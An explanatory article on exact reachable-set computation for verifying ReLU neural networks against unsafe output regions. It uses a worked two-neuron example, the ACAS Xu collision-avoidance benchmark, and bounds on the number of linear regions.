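# Reachable-set computation for verifying ReLU neural networks against unsafe output regions

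## What does it mean to verify a network against an unsafe output region?

Neural network verification applies formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check hardware and software) to trained networks. It aims to prove a statement about a network's outputs for every input in a given set, including inputs on which nobody has run it. The statement usually specifies the set of inputs, such as all the sensor readings a drone could receive while another aircraft is flying straight at it, and the outputs that must never occur for those inputs, such as advice to continue as before.

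Reachable-set methods compute the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the chosen inputs, or a larger set that contains it and is easier to compute, and then check whether it overlaps the forbidden outputs. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) showed how to compute the set exactly for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

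### Why testing cannot settle the matter

The ordinary way to check a network is to run it on many inputs. A single output in the unsafe region is a counterexample that anyone can reproduce, but an output outside the region shows only that the network is safe on that one input. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out that the input space is effectively infinite, and that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside it. ReLU networks are continuous, so nearby inputs give nearby outputs, but for any finite list of tests one can build a second network that agrees with the first on every test and still enters the unsafe region somewhere between them. Samples can support a proof only together with a bound on how much the output can change between them.

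Random testing can easily miss unsafe behavior, as Bak and Tran (2022) show in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks choose the turns. They simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters between two aircraft. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the 150 million runs produced only seven near-collisions, so at least 93 of the batches contained none. A search that worked backwards from near-collisions usually found one in less than a minute. The random runs also missed the danger at high speeds. In these encounters, they never produced a near-collision with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

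An earlier evaluation tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged this insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but checking them all is impractical because even five 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁸. Enumeration becomes practical if one first rounds everything to a coarse grid, as Bak and Tran did with the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft. The resulting proof covers the rounded system but does not establish whether the original system is safe.

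### The problem in symbols

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through its layers in order, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b and applies the activation function to every entry:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The result is the input of the next layer. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Write F for the function that the whole network computes. Following Xiang and colleagues, the verification problem then consists of these parts:

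- the input set X, which contains every input under consideration;
- the reachable set Y = {F(x) : x in X}, which contains every output the network produces from X and nothing else;
- the safe set S of acceptable outputs;
- the unsafe region U, the complement of S, which contains all other outputs.

The network is safe for these inputs if and only if the reachable set Y and the unsafe region U have no point in common (Y ∩ U = ∅). Equivalently, no input x in X has its output F(x) in U.

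Practitioners often write a specification by describing what would violate the desired property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each specification file in the annual competition describes a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that no input fits the description and the network has passed, while "satisfiable" means that it has failed. Newcomers tend to confuse the two results.

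### An example network

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so that the input set X is a square. Its hidden layer has two neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2 − 1, h2 = ReLU(z2)

and its output layer, which has no ReLU, computes

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1 − h2.

For the input (0.5, 0.25), z1 = 0.75 and z2 = 0.5 − 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The first ReLU passes its value on and the second returns zero, so h = (0.75, 0) and the output is (0.75, 0.75). For the input (0.8, −0.4), z = (0.4, 0.2). Both neurons are on, so h = z and the output is (0.6, 0.2).

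Three unsafe regions will serve as tests:

- Region A: y1 ≥ 1.5.
- Region B: y1 ≥ 2.25.
- Region C: the box 1.4 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.6, 0.4 ≤ y2 ≤ 0.6.

Each unsafe region is a separate specification with its own safe set. For A the safe set is the half-plane y1 < 1.5, and for C it is the whole plane with a small square cut out. Region A contains region B, so a proof of safety against A would also prove safety against B. Both outputs computed above lie outside all three regions, but this doesn't prove that the other inputs in the input square are safe.

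### Polyhedra and linear programs

Each of these regions is a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. These are written together as Ax ≤ b, where the matrix A has one row for each inequality. A bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. The input square is a polytope defined by x1 ≤ 1, −x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1. Region C is also a polytope, but regions A and B are unbounded. Every polyhedron is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A union of polyhedra need not be convex. If the input set of a ReLU network is a polyhedron or a union of polyhedra, the exact reachable set is a union of polyhedra.

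A polytope can also be described by its corners, as the set of all their weighted averages (with non-negative weights that add up to one). For the input square, the corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Inequalities are more convenient for intersecting two polytopes, because one only has to combine the two lists. Corners make it easier to push a polytope through a layer's weights and biases. One applies them to each corner, and the weighted averages of the results form the new polytope. However, corners can far outnumber inequalities. A cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ corners, which makes 10 against 32 for five inputs, and 1,568 against 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

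A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression over a polyhedron. Over the input square, for instance, the largest value of z2 = x1 − x2 − 1 is 1, at the corner (1, −1), and the smallest is −3, at (−1, 1). In a simpler variant, the task is only to find whether all the inequalities can hold together. For example, the square contains no point with x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5, because adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for such problems, either finds a point that satisfies every inequality or establishes that none exists.

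Linear programs alone aren't enough to verify a ReLU network. Weights, biases and most specifications can be expressed as linear inequalities, but the bend in the ReLU can't. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

### What a larger set can prove

Because the exact reachable set Y can take a lot of computation to find, many methods compute an over-approximation Ŷ, a set that contains all of Y and possibly more. If Ŷ has no point in U, then neither does Y, so the network is safe however crude the over-approximation is.

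A network may still be safe when an over-approximation of its reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. Suppose a network has a single output, the unsafe region is y ≥ 1.2, and a method returns the interval from 0 to 1.5 as its over-approximation. The true reachable set might run from 0 to 1, in which case the network is safe and the overlap is an artefact of the method. It could also run from 0 to 1.3, in which case the network is unsafe. The returned interval is consistent with both cases. To distinguish them, one can compute a tighter set or look for an actual input that produces an unsafe output.

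Testing has the opposite weakness. It can prove that a network is unsafe by finding an output in U, but it can't prove that the network is safe, because a finite sample may produce only some of the outputs in Y.

| Set computed | It misses the unsafe region | It meets the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of sampled inputs (inside Y) | no verdict | UNSAFE |
| Exact reachable set Y | SAFE | UNSAFE |
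| Over-approximation (contains Y) | SAFE | no verdict |

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call the search for a counterexample "falsification". They distinguish it from verification because it is good at finding bugs but offers weaker guarantees. In practice, verification tools do both.

A verification method is sound if every definite verdict it gives, SAFE or UNSAFE, is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that always returns UNKNOWN is sound and one that picks SAFE or UNSAFE at random is complete. An over-approximation method is sound as long as it returns UNKNOWN when the set it computes intersects the unsafe region, but it is not complete. Methods that compute the exact reachable set can be both, and Xiang and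 colleagues describe their results as sound for both safe and unsafe conclusions.

Authors define soundness slightly differently. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if its "holds" verdicts are right, and count a wrong "violated" verdict as a failure of completeness. A method that reports a violation whenever its over-approximation touches the unsafe region is therefore sound by their definition, but not by the stricter one above.

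Soundness is in the first place a property of a method on paper, with exact real numbers. Programs mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, then wrote an implementation in floating point for the sake of speed, and said openly that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Ordinary programming mistakes come on top. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main track. The count was 1 for α,β-CROWN, the winner, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer. (Since a missing counterexample counts too, these are not all false proofs of safety.)

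Such errors are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answers to difficult problems in advance. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, addresses this by using specifications with planted counterexamples that the usual search techniques tend to miss. A tool that declares one of those networks safe is certainly wrong. When an output is very close to the edge of an unsafe region, there may be no definite answer. Ladner and colleagues note that such a point can fall on either side depending on how a computer evaluates the network, and the organisers could make the outcome reproducible only by standardising the software that checks it.

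### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Verification research relies heavily on one family of benchmark networks, built for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision-avoidance system, issues turn advisories when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The original design looks up its advisories in a table of scores that takes more than two gigabytes, too much for the onboard computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how neural networks can replace the table and perform equally well in simulation. The prototype that became the benchmark needs less than three megabytes.

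It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Every network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs, which makes about 13,000 weights and biases. As in the small example above, the output neurons have no activation function (*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

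Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and coming closer. With the upper limits on speed from the system's operating range, its input set is a five-dimensional box:

| Input | Meaning | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to own heading (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 |
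| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to own heading (radians) | 3.10 to π |
| v_own | own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 |

In this situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The unsafe region is therefore the set of outputs where its score is less than or equal to each of the other four. These four linear inequalities define a single polyhedron in the five-dimensional output space.

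The shape of the unsafe region depends on the property. Under Property 1, the score for clear of conflict must stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, so one inequality defines the unsafe region, as with regions A and B. Under Property 5, "strong right" must have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. An output violates this property if any of the other four advisories has a lower score, so the unsafe region is a union of four half-spaces, which a verifier can check one at a time.

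In the current benchmark, the first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 problems. These problems once took anywhere from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

All ten properties concern a single evaluation of a network. The aircraft runs the networks once a second and moves between evaluations, so proving all ten would not prove that it avoids collisions. Bak and Tran examined the repeated cycle of advisories and motion under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. In one of the failures they found, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path.

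## How is the exact output set of a ReLU network computed layer by layer?

A ReLU layer is nonlinear only because its neurons switch on and off. The record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is that input's activation pattern. For inputs that share a pattern, the layer is an affine map, which means that it multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The method that Xiang and colleagues set out in December 2017 divides the input set so that each part has a single pattern, and maps each part separately. For each layer, the steps are:

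1. Apply the weights and biases to every point of the incoming polyhedron.
2. Cut the resulting set into parts, one for each activation pattern.
3. In each part, set the coordinates of the switched-off neurons to zero.
4. Collect the results, and pass each of them to the next layer as an incoming polyhedron.

The polyhedra that leave the last layer are the pieces of the reachable set. An output layer without ReLU needs only the first step.

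### The formula for one piece

Suppose that a layer has n neurons and receives the polyhedron Ax ≤ b. Xiang and colleagues write the biases as θ, to keep them apart from the b in these inequalities, so the values before the ReLU are z = Wx + θ. There are three cases:

- If every neuron is on, the ReLU changes nothing and the output is z.
- If every neuron is off, the output is the zero vector. However large this part of the set was, only a single point remains.
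- If some neurons are on and others off, the "on" coordinates keep their values and the others become zero. This case covers 2ⁿ − 2 of the 2ⁿ patterns.

One formula describes all three. Let P be the matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on, a 0 for each neuron that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by P keeps the "on" coordinates and erases the rest. With I for the identity matrix, multiplying by I − P does the opposite. The piece for pattern P is then

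{ P(Wx + θ) : Ax ≤ b, (I − P)(Wx + θ) ≤ 0, P(Wx + θ) ≥ 0 }.

The first condition keeps x in the incoming polyhedron. The second requires z to be zero or less for neurons that are off, and the third requires it to be zero or more for neurons that are on. A neuron with z equal to zero counts as both on and off, but its output is zero either way, so the overlap adds no false outputs.

The union of these pieces is exactly the reachable set of the layer. Every input x satisfies the conditions for at least one pattern, and its output P(Wx + θ) lies in that pattern's piece, so the union contains every output of the layer. Conversely, every point in a piece is the layer's output for some x that satisfies that pattern's conditions.

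### Why the pieces are always polyhedra

The procedure can be repeated at the next layer only if each piece is again a polyhedron. Cutting a polyhedron by activation pattern produces polyhedra, because it only adds linear inequalities. The affine map also sends polyhedra to polyhedra, but showing this takes a little more argument.

The pairs (x, z) with Ax ≤ b and z = Wx + θ form a polyhedron in a larger space, since each equation is equivalent to two inequalities. The image of the map is the set of all z in these pairs, and we can find it by eliminating the coordinates of x one at a time. For a coordinate t, each inequality either doesn't involve t or can be rearranged into a lower or upper bound on t. A suitable value of t exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds any upper bound. We therefore keep the inequalities that don't involve t and replace the others with "this lower bound ≤ that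 upper bound" for every pair. Eliminating every coordinate of x this way leaves a finite list of linear inequalities in z, so the image is a polyhedron. The same argument applies to multiplication by P, which is also an affine map.

Each incoming polyhedron therefore produces at most 2ⁿ polyhedra, so a layer maps a finite union of polyhedra to another finite union of polyhedra. Applying this layer by layer gives Xiang and colleagues' lemma that if the input set is a union of polyhedra, so is the output set of every layer.

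Eliminating coordinates can require a lot of computation because removing one with 20 lower bounds and 20 upper bounds can create 400 inequalities, most of them redundant. In their teaching version of the method, Liu and colleagues instead convert the polytope to its corners, map them, and convert the result back to inequalities.

### The example network worked through

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 − 1. These two equations can be solved for the inputs:

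x1 = (z1 + z2 + 1)/2, x2 = (z1 − z2 − 1)/2.

Substituting them into −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 gives

|z1 + (z2 + 1)| ≤ 2 and |z1 − (z2 + 1)| ≤ 2,

which together are equivalent to |z1| + |z2 + 1| ≤ 2. So the first step turns the input square into a diamond with its centre at (0, −1) and corners at (2, −1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −3). Both coordinate axes pass through the inside of the diamond, so all four activation patterns occur.

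| Neurons on | Corners of this part of the diamond | Hidden piece | Output piece | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | the same triangle | triangle (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 1/16 |
| first only | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1), (0, −3) | segment (0, 0) to (2, 0) | segment (0, 0) to (2, 2) | 7/16 |
| second only | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | segment (0, 0) to (0, 1) | segment (0, 0) to (1, −1) | 1/16 |
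| neither | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, −1), (0, −3) | point (0, 0) | point (0, 0) | 7/16 |

The hidden piece is an edge of the triangle when only the second neuron is on, and a corner when neither is on. Both pieces are already in the triangle, so dropping them leaves the union unchanged. The hidden set is therefore the triangle h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0, h1 + h2 ≤ 1, together with the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

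The output layer computes y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2. Applying this to the corners gives the reachable set Y, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) together with the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The first half of the segment is an edge of the triangle, so the set looks like a triangle with a spike. The input (1, 1) produces the tip of the spike, (2, 2).

Y is not convex, because it contains the points (2, 2) and (1, −1) but not their midpoint, (1.5, 0.5). Almost all of the two-dimensional part of Y comes from one sixteenth of the input square, and the network maps seven sixteenths of the square to the origin.

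### An error in the published theorem

The main theorem of the 2017 paper, Theorem 3, omits the outer P. For mixed patterns, it gives the set of all Wx + θ that satisfy the conditions, instead of the set of all P(Wx + θ). The paper's earlier derivation starts correctly with the output y = Px but then continues with y = x. The theorem also has a minus sign before one Pθ, while its proof and the algorithm have the correct plus sign. The follow-up paper, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018), also omits the P. Liu and colleagues include it.

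In the example network, the input (0.5, 0.25) gives z = (0.75, −0.75), so only the first neuron is on. Without P, the formula returns (0.75, −0.75) as the hidden vector, although a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. The output layer then maps this vector to (0, 1.5) instead of the network's actual output, (0.75, 0.75).

The formula also misses true outputs. Without P, y1 never exceeds 1 in any piece, so the spike beyond (1, 1) disappears. Someone who applied the printed formula literally would conclude that the network is safe against region A (y1 ≥ 1.5), but the input (1, 1) produces an output in that region.

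The mistake is probably only in the text. The paper's drawing of the mixed case correctly shows the pieces lying on the axes, and a test of the program found no sampled outputs outside the computed set.

### Going neuron by neuron

As published, the 2017 algorithm loops over all 2ⁿ patterns for every incoming polyhedron and discards those that produce an empty set. A layer of 7 neurons has 128 patterns, and a layer of 50, as in the ACAS Xu networks, has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At a million patterns per second, processing a single polyhedron in one 50-neuron layer would take 36 years.

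Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, avoid the loop by treating one neuron at a time. Their stepReLU operation splits a set at z_i = 0, keeps the part with z_i ≥ 0, and sets z_i to zero in the other part. The next neuron's step then operates on the resulting sets. If a combination of signs for the first few neurons is impossible, the method never tries the many patterns that contain it. A layer of n neurons takes n steps and can still produce 2ⁿ pieces in the worst case.

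In the example network, the step for the first neuron cuts the diamond along the vertical axis. The right half is a triangle with corners (0, 1), (2, −1) and (0, −3). The left half flattens to the segment from (0, −3) to (0, 1), which is an edge of that triangle. After each cut, Tran and colleagues check whether one part lies inside the other and delete it if so, which leaves only the triangle here. The step for the second neuron cuts this triangle at z2 = 0. The upper part is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the lower part flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). These are the two hidden pieces found above.

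The order in which the neurons are processed doesn't affect the final set, but it can change the amount of work. Processing the second neuron first leaves a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). Both must then be cut for the first neuron, so it takes three cuts in total to reach the same two pieces.

Many cuts are unnecessary because the neuron stays in the same state across the whole set. Before splitting the set of z-values, Tran and colleagues compute the smallest box around it, using linear programs to find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. If the lowest value of z_i is zero or more, the neuron is always on and its step can be skipped. If the highest value is below zero, the neuron is always off, and z_i can be set to zero across the whole set without a cut. Only unstable neurons, whose z_i can be either negative or positive,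 require a cut.

In the example, z1 ranges from −2 to 2 and z2 from −3 to 1 over the input square, so both neurons are unstable. If both inputs instead lie between 0 and 0.5, z1 ranges from 0 to 1 and z2 from −1.5 to −0.5. The first neuron is then always on and the second always off, so no cut is needed, and the reachable set is the single segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The same network can therefore be easy or hard to analyse, depending on the input set.

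Tran and colleagues ran their exact method on several ACAS Xu networks, using a four-core desktop computer. The input sets came from properties 3 and 4, which both place an intruder straight ahead of the drone. In property 3 the intruder is approaching, and in property 4 it is moving away, but more slowly than the drone is flying.

| Property | Network | Pieces in the output set | stepReLU operations spared | Time to compute the set (seconds) |
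|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-4 | 345 | 6,599 | 4,636 |
| 3 | 2-9 | 188 | 3,193 | 2,136 |
| 3 | 5-9 | 107 | 2,489 | 1,036 |
| 4 | 2-9 | 16 | 436 | 249 |
| 4 | 3-8 | 295 | 3,975 | 3,281 |
| 4 | 5-7 | 34 | 1,838 | 522 |

Each of these networks has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the computation ended with at most 345 polyhedra. Even so, the method took up to an hour and a quarter for one property of one small network. The last two layers usually took more than half of the time, because by then there are many polyhedra and each has accumulated many inequalities from earlier cuts. The paper also describes schemes that replace polyhedra with boxes, which are faster but not exact.

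### The 2017 experiment

Xiang and colleagues tested their original algorithm on a network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLU neurons each, and two outputs without ReLU. The weights and biases were random. The input set was the cube in which each input lies between −1 and 1.

The first hidden layer produced 20 pieces, and the seventh produced 1,250. The output layer maps each piece without splitting it, so the reachable set consisted of 1,250 polygons in the plane, some of which may overlap or be degenerate. The computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop processor. Because each polyhedron can be processed independently, the computation was also run in parallel on four cores, which reduced the time to 705 seconds, a speed-up of 1.76, well short of fourfold.

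In a test on 8,000 inputs from a regular grid, every network output fell inside the computed set. Such a test can show that the set is too small but not that it is too large, so the claim that the set is exact depends on the proof.

The network is small, with 49 hidden neurons in total, fewer than in a single hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network. Whether the method can handle larger networks depends mainly on how the number of pieces grows.

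### How many pieces can there be?

Xiang and colleagues give the simplest upper bound. A layer of n neurons multiplies the number of polyhedra by at most 2ⁿ, so seven layers of 7 neurons produce at most 2⁴⁹ pieces, or about 560 trillion. They note that the true number is smaller because many patterns are empty. In their network, the count grew by a factor of 62.5 between the first and last hidden layers, so it roughly doubled per layer, while the bound allows a factor of 128 per layer.

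Geometry gives a better bound for the first layer. Each neuron in that layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. These boundaries divide the space into cells, and each activation pattern that occurs corresponds to one cell. Two lines can divide a plane into four cells, so the example network can have all four patterns. Three lines make at most seven cells, because the third line can cross only three of the existing four, so a layer with three neurons and two inputs never produces at least one of the eight patterns.

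Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use the general formula, which goes back to the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

cells, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 7 planes in 3 dimensions this is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64, half of the 128 patterns. The experiment found 20 pieces after the first layer. The formula counts cells in the whole of space, and many of them lie outside the input cube.

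The saving is large for wide layers. With 5 inputs and 50 neurons, as in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives about 2.4 million cells, compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns. When n is much larger than d, the number of cells is close to nᵈ/d!, so doubling the layer's width multiplies the number of cells by about 8 for three inputs and about 32 for five. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible and there is no saving.

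A later neuron's boundary is flat within each cell formed by the earlier layers, but it can bend where it crosses into another cell. Each new layer can therefore divide every existing cell, so the number of cells can multiply from layer to layer. For example, the function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it has two linear parts on that interval. Applying t to its own output gives four linear parts, and each further application doubles the number. Ten applications use 20 neurons in ten layers and produce 1,024 parts, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21.

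A complicated function can have a simple reachable set. In this example, each of the 1,024 parts maps onto the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the reachable set is just that interval. A layer-by-layer method would still keep 1,024 copies of it unless it compared pieces from different branches. The containment test of Tran and colleagues compares only the two halves of the same cut, so it would not detect these duplicates.

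*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For the architecture of the 2017 experiment, the paper's lower bound, as Serra and colleagues state it, means that some choice of weights gives at least 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) regions. The upper bound of Serra and colleagues is 64⁷ = 2⁴².

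Their proof also explains why some pieces stop multiplying. Within one activation pattern, the dimension of a piece can't exceed the number of neurons that are on in any layer so far, and once it has fallen, no later layer can raise it. In the example network, one piece shrank to a segment because only one neuron was on, and another shrank to a point. In a deeper network, a layer of 7 neurons could cut a segment into at most 8 parts and could not cut a point. A narrow layer near the input limits the dimension of every later piece in the network. If the first layer has one neuron, everything after it depends on a single number, and all later boundaries are parallel in the input space.

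Few weight settings give a ReLU network close to the exponential maximum number of linear regions. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a small random change to these weights drastically reduces the number of regions, and in a typical random network each neuron adds only a constant number of regions along a line through the input space.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend this to more inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the random weights and biases, the average number of regions in a cube of inputs has an upper bound that depends on the total number of neurons but not on the number of layers. A heuristic argument suggests that the average number of regions in the entire input space is at most about Nᵈ/d! for N neurons and d inputs, the same as for a single layer. For 49 neurons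 and 3 inputs, this is about 19,600.

Their explanation is that a neuron creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves. The neuron's own input must then either swing over a very wide range or oscillate in a narrow range around exactly the right threshold. Random weights rarely produce either behaviour, and training does not seem to find weights that do easily. In experiments with networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space began near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data. The same held approximately for networks trained to memorise random data, a task for which more regions should be useful. The theorem gives no guarantee for trained networks, because its constants could grow during training.

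The estimates for the network of the 2017 experiment are far apart:

| Number of activation patterns or pieces | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound given by Xiang and colleagues | 2⁴⁹ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bound given by Serra and colleagues | 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 × 10¹² |
| Number that some choice of weights attains or exceeds | 2²⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Estimate for random weights, after Hanin and Rolnick | about 19,600 |
| Pieces found in the experiment | 1,250 |

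The first four rows cover the whole input space and the last row covers a cube, so some of the gap between the last two rows is expected.

If trained networks behave like random ones, depth is less of an obstacle to exact computation than the worst case suggests, and the number of inputs is a greater obstacle because it appears in the exponent. Only inputs that vary count toward this number. Tran and colleagues analysed networks that read 784-pixel images, but they let only 7 of the pixels change. On one core, the exact method took 244 seconds for a network with 141 neurons and 685 seconds for one with 250. It timed out on a network with 1,000 neurons in two layers.

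There is probably no fast way, in general, to find the number of pieces before starting the computation. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions of a region in the literature. On one small network in their paper, these give counts between 3 and 7. Defining regions by activation pattern gives the largest count, and this definition matches the exact method's pieces before any are dropped. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with a single hidden layer, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of counting problems that researchers believe to be intractable. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count roughly is NP-hard under most of the definitions.

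## How is the output set checked against the unsafe region, and how hard is the check?

A network is unsafe if and only if at least one piece of its reachable set shares a point with the unsafe region. The pieces are polyhedra, and in most specifications the unsafe region is also a polyhedron or a union of a few. A linear program can therefore check each pair of polyhedra for a shared point.

### One linear program for each pair

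Suppose a piece of the output set consists of all y with Ay ≤ b, and one polyhedron of the unsafe region consists of all y with Cy ≤ d. The verifier solves a linear program to find whether any y satisfies both sets of inequalities. If such a y exists for any pair of piece and polyhedron, the network is unsafe. Otherwise, it is safe. With N pieces and K unsafe polyhedra, this takes at most N × K linear programs.

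The example network's reachable set consists of a triangle and a line segment. The triangle is the set of points with y1 ≤ 1, y2 ≤ y1 and −y2 ≤ y1, and the segment is the set of points with y2 = y1 and 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2.

| Unsafe region | Triangle | Segment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: y1 ≥ 1.5 | no common point, since y1 ≤ 1 | common points, such as (1.5, 1.5) | UNSAFE |
| B: y1 ≥ 2.25 | no common point, since y1 ≤ 1 | no common point, since y1 ≤ 2 | SAFE |
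| C: 1.4 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.6, 0.4 ≤ y2 ≤ 0.6 | no common point, since y1 ≤ 1 | no common point, since y1 = y2 rules out y1 ≥ 1.4 with y2 ≤ 0.6 | SAFE |

Region C lies in the gap between the two pieces. Its centre is the midpoint of two reachable outputs, (2, 2) and (1, −1), so any convex set that contains the reachable set also intersects region C. The exact method can prove safety here because it represents the pieces separately.

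Xiang and colleagues checked their random network, whose reachable set has 1,250 pieces, against two unsafe regions, each a square of side 2 in the output plane. The network is safe for the square centred at (0, 0) and unsafe for the one centred at (0, 5), which is defined by the inequalities y1 ≤ 1, −y1 ≤ 1, y2 ≤ 6 and −y2 ≤ −4. (The paper's general formula for these inequalities has a misprint, as it uses the third and fourth components of a centre that has only two.) Reaching the SAFE verdict takes up to 1,250 linear programs with two unknowns each, which is little work compared with computing the pieces.

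### When the specification describes the safe set

Specifications often state which outputs are safe. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues takes the safe set as input, expressed as a union of polyhedra, and tests the reachable set against that set's complement. Their example specifies the unsafe squares directly, so it doesn't need to compute a complement.

A point lies outside a polyhedron if it violates at least one of the polyhedron's inequalities. The complement of a polyhedron with k inequalities is therefore a union of k half-spaces, and the verifier solves k linear programs for each piece of the output set. For example, if the outputs of the example network should stay in the square −1 ≤ y1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 2, the unsafe region consists of four half-planes: y1 > 2, y1 < −1, y2 > 2 and y2 < −1.

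If the safe set is a union of polyhedra, an unsafe point lies outside all of them, so it violates at least one inequality of each. The verifier has to consider every way of choosing one inequality per polyhedron. Ten safe squares with four inequalities each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, although many of these cannot be satisfied. Testing whether each piece lies inside a single safe polyhedron would be quicker, but this test can fail on a safe network because a piece may stretch across two adjacent safe polyhedra. Liu and colleagues avoid the combinations by assuming that the safe set is either one polytope or the complement of one.

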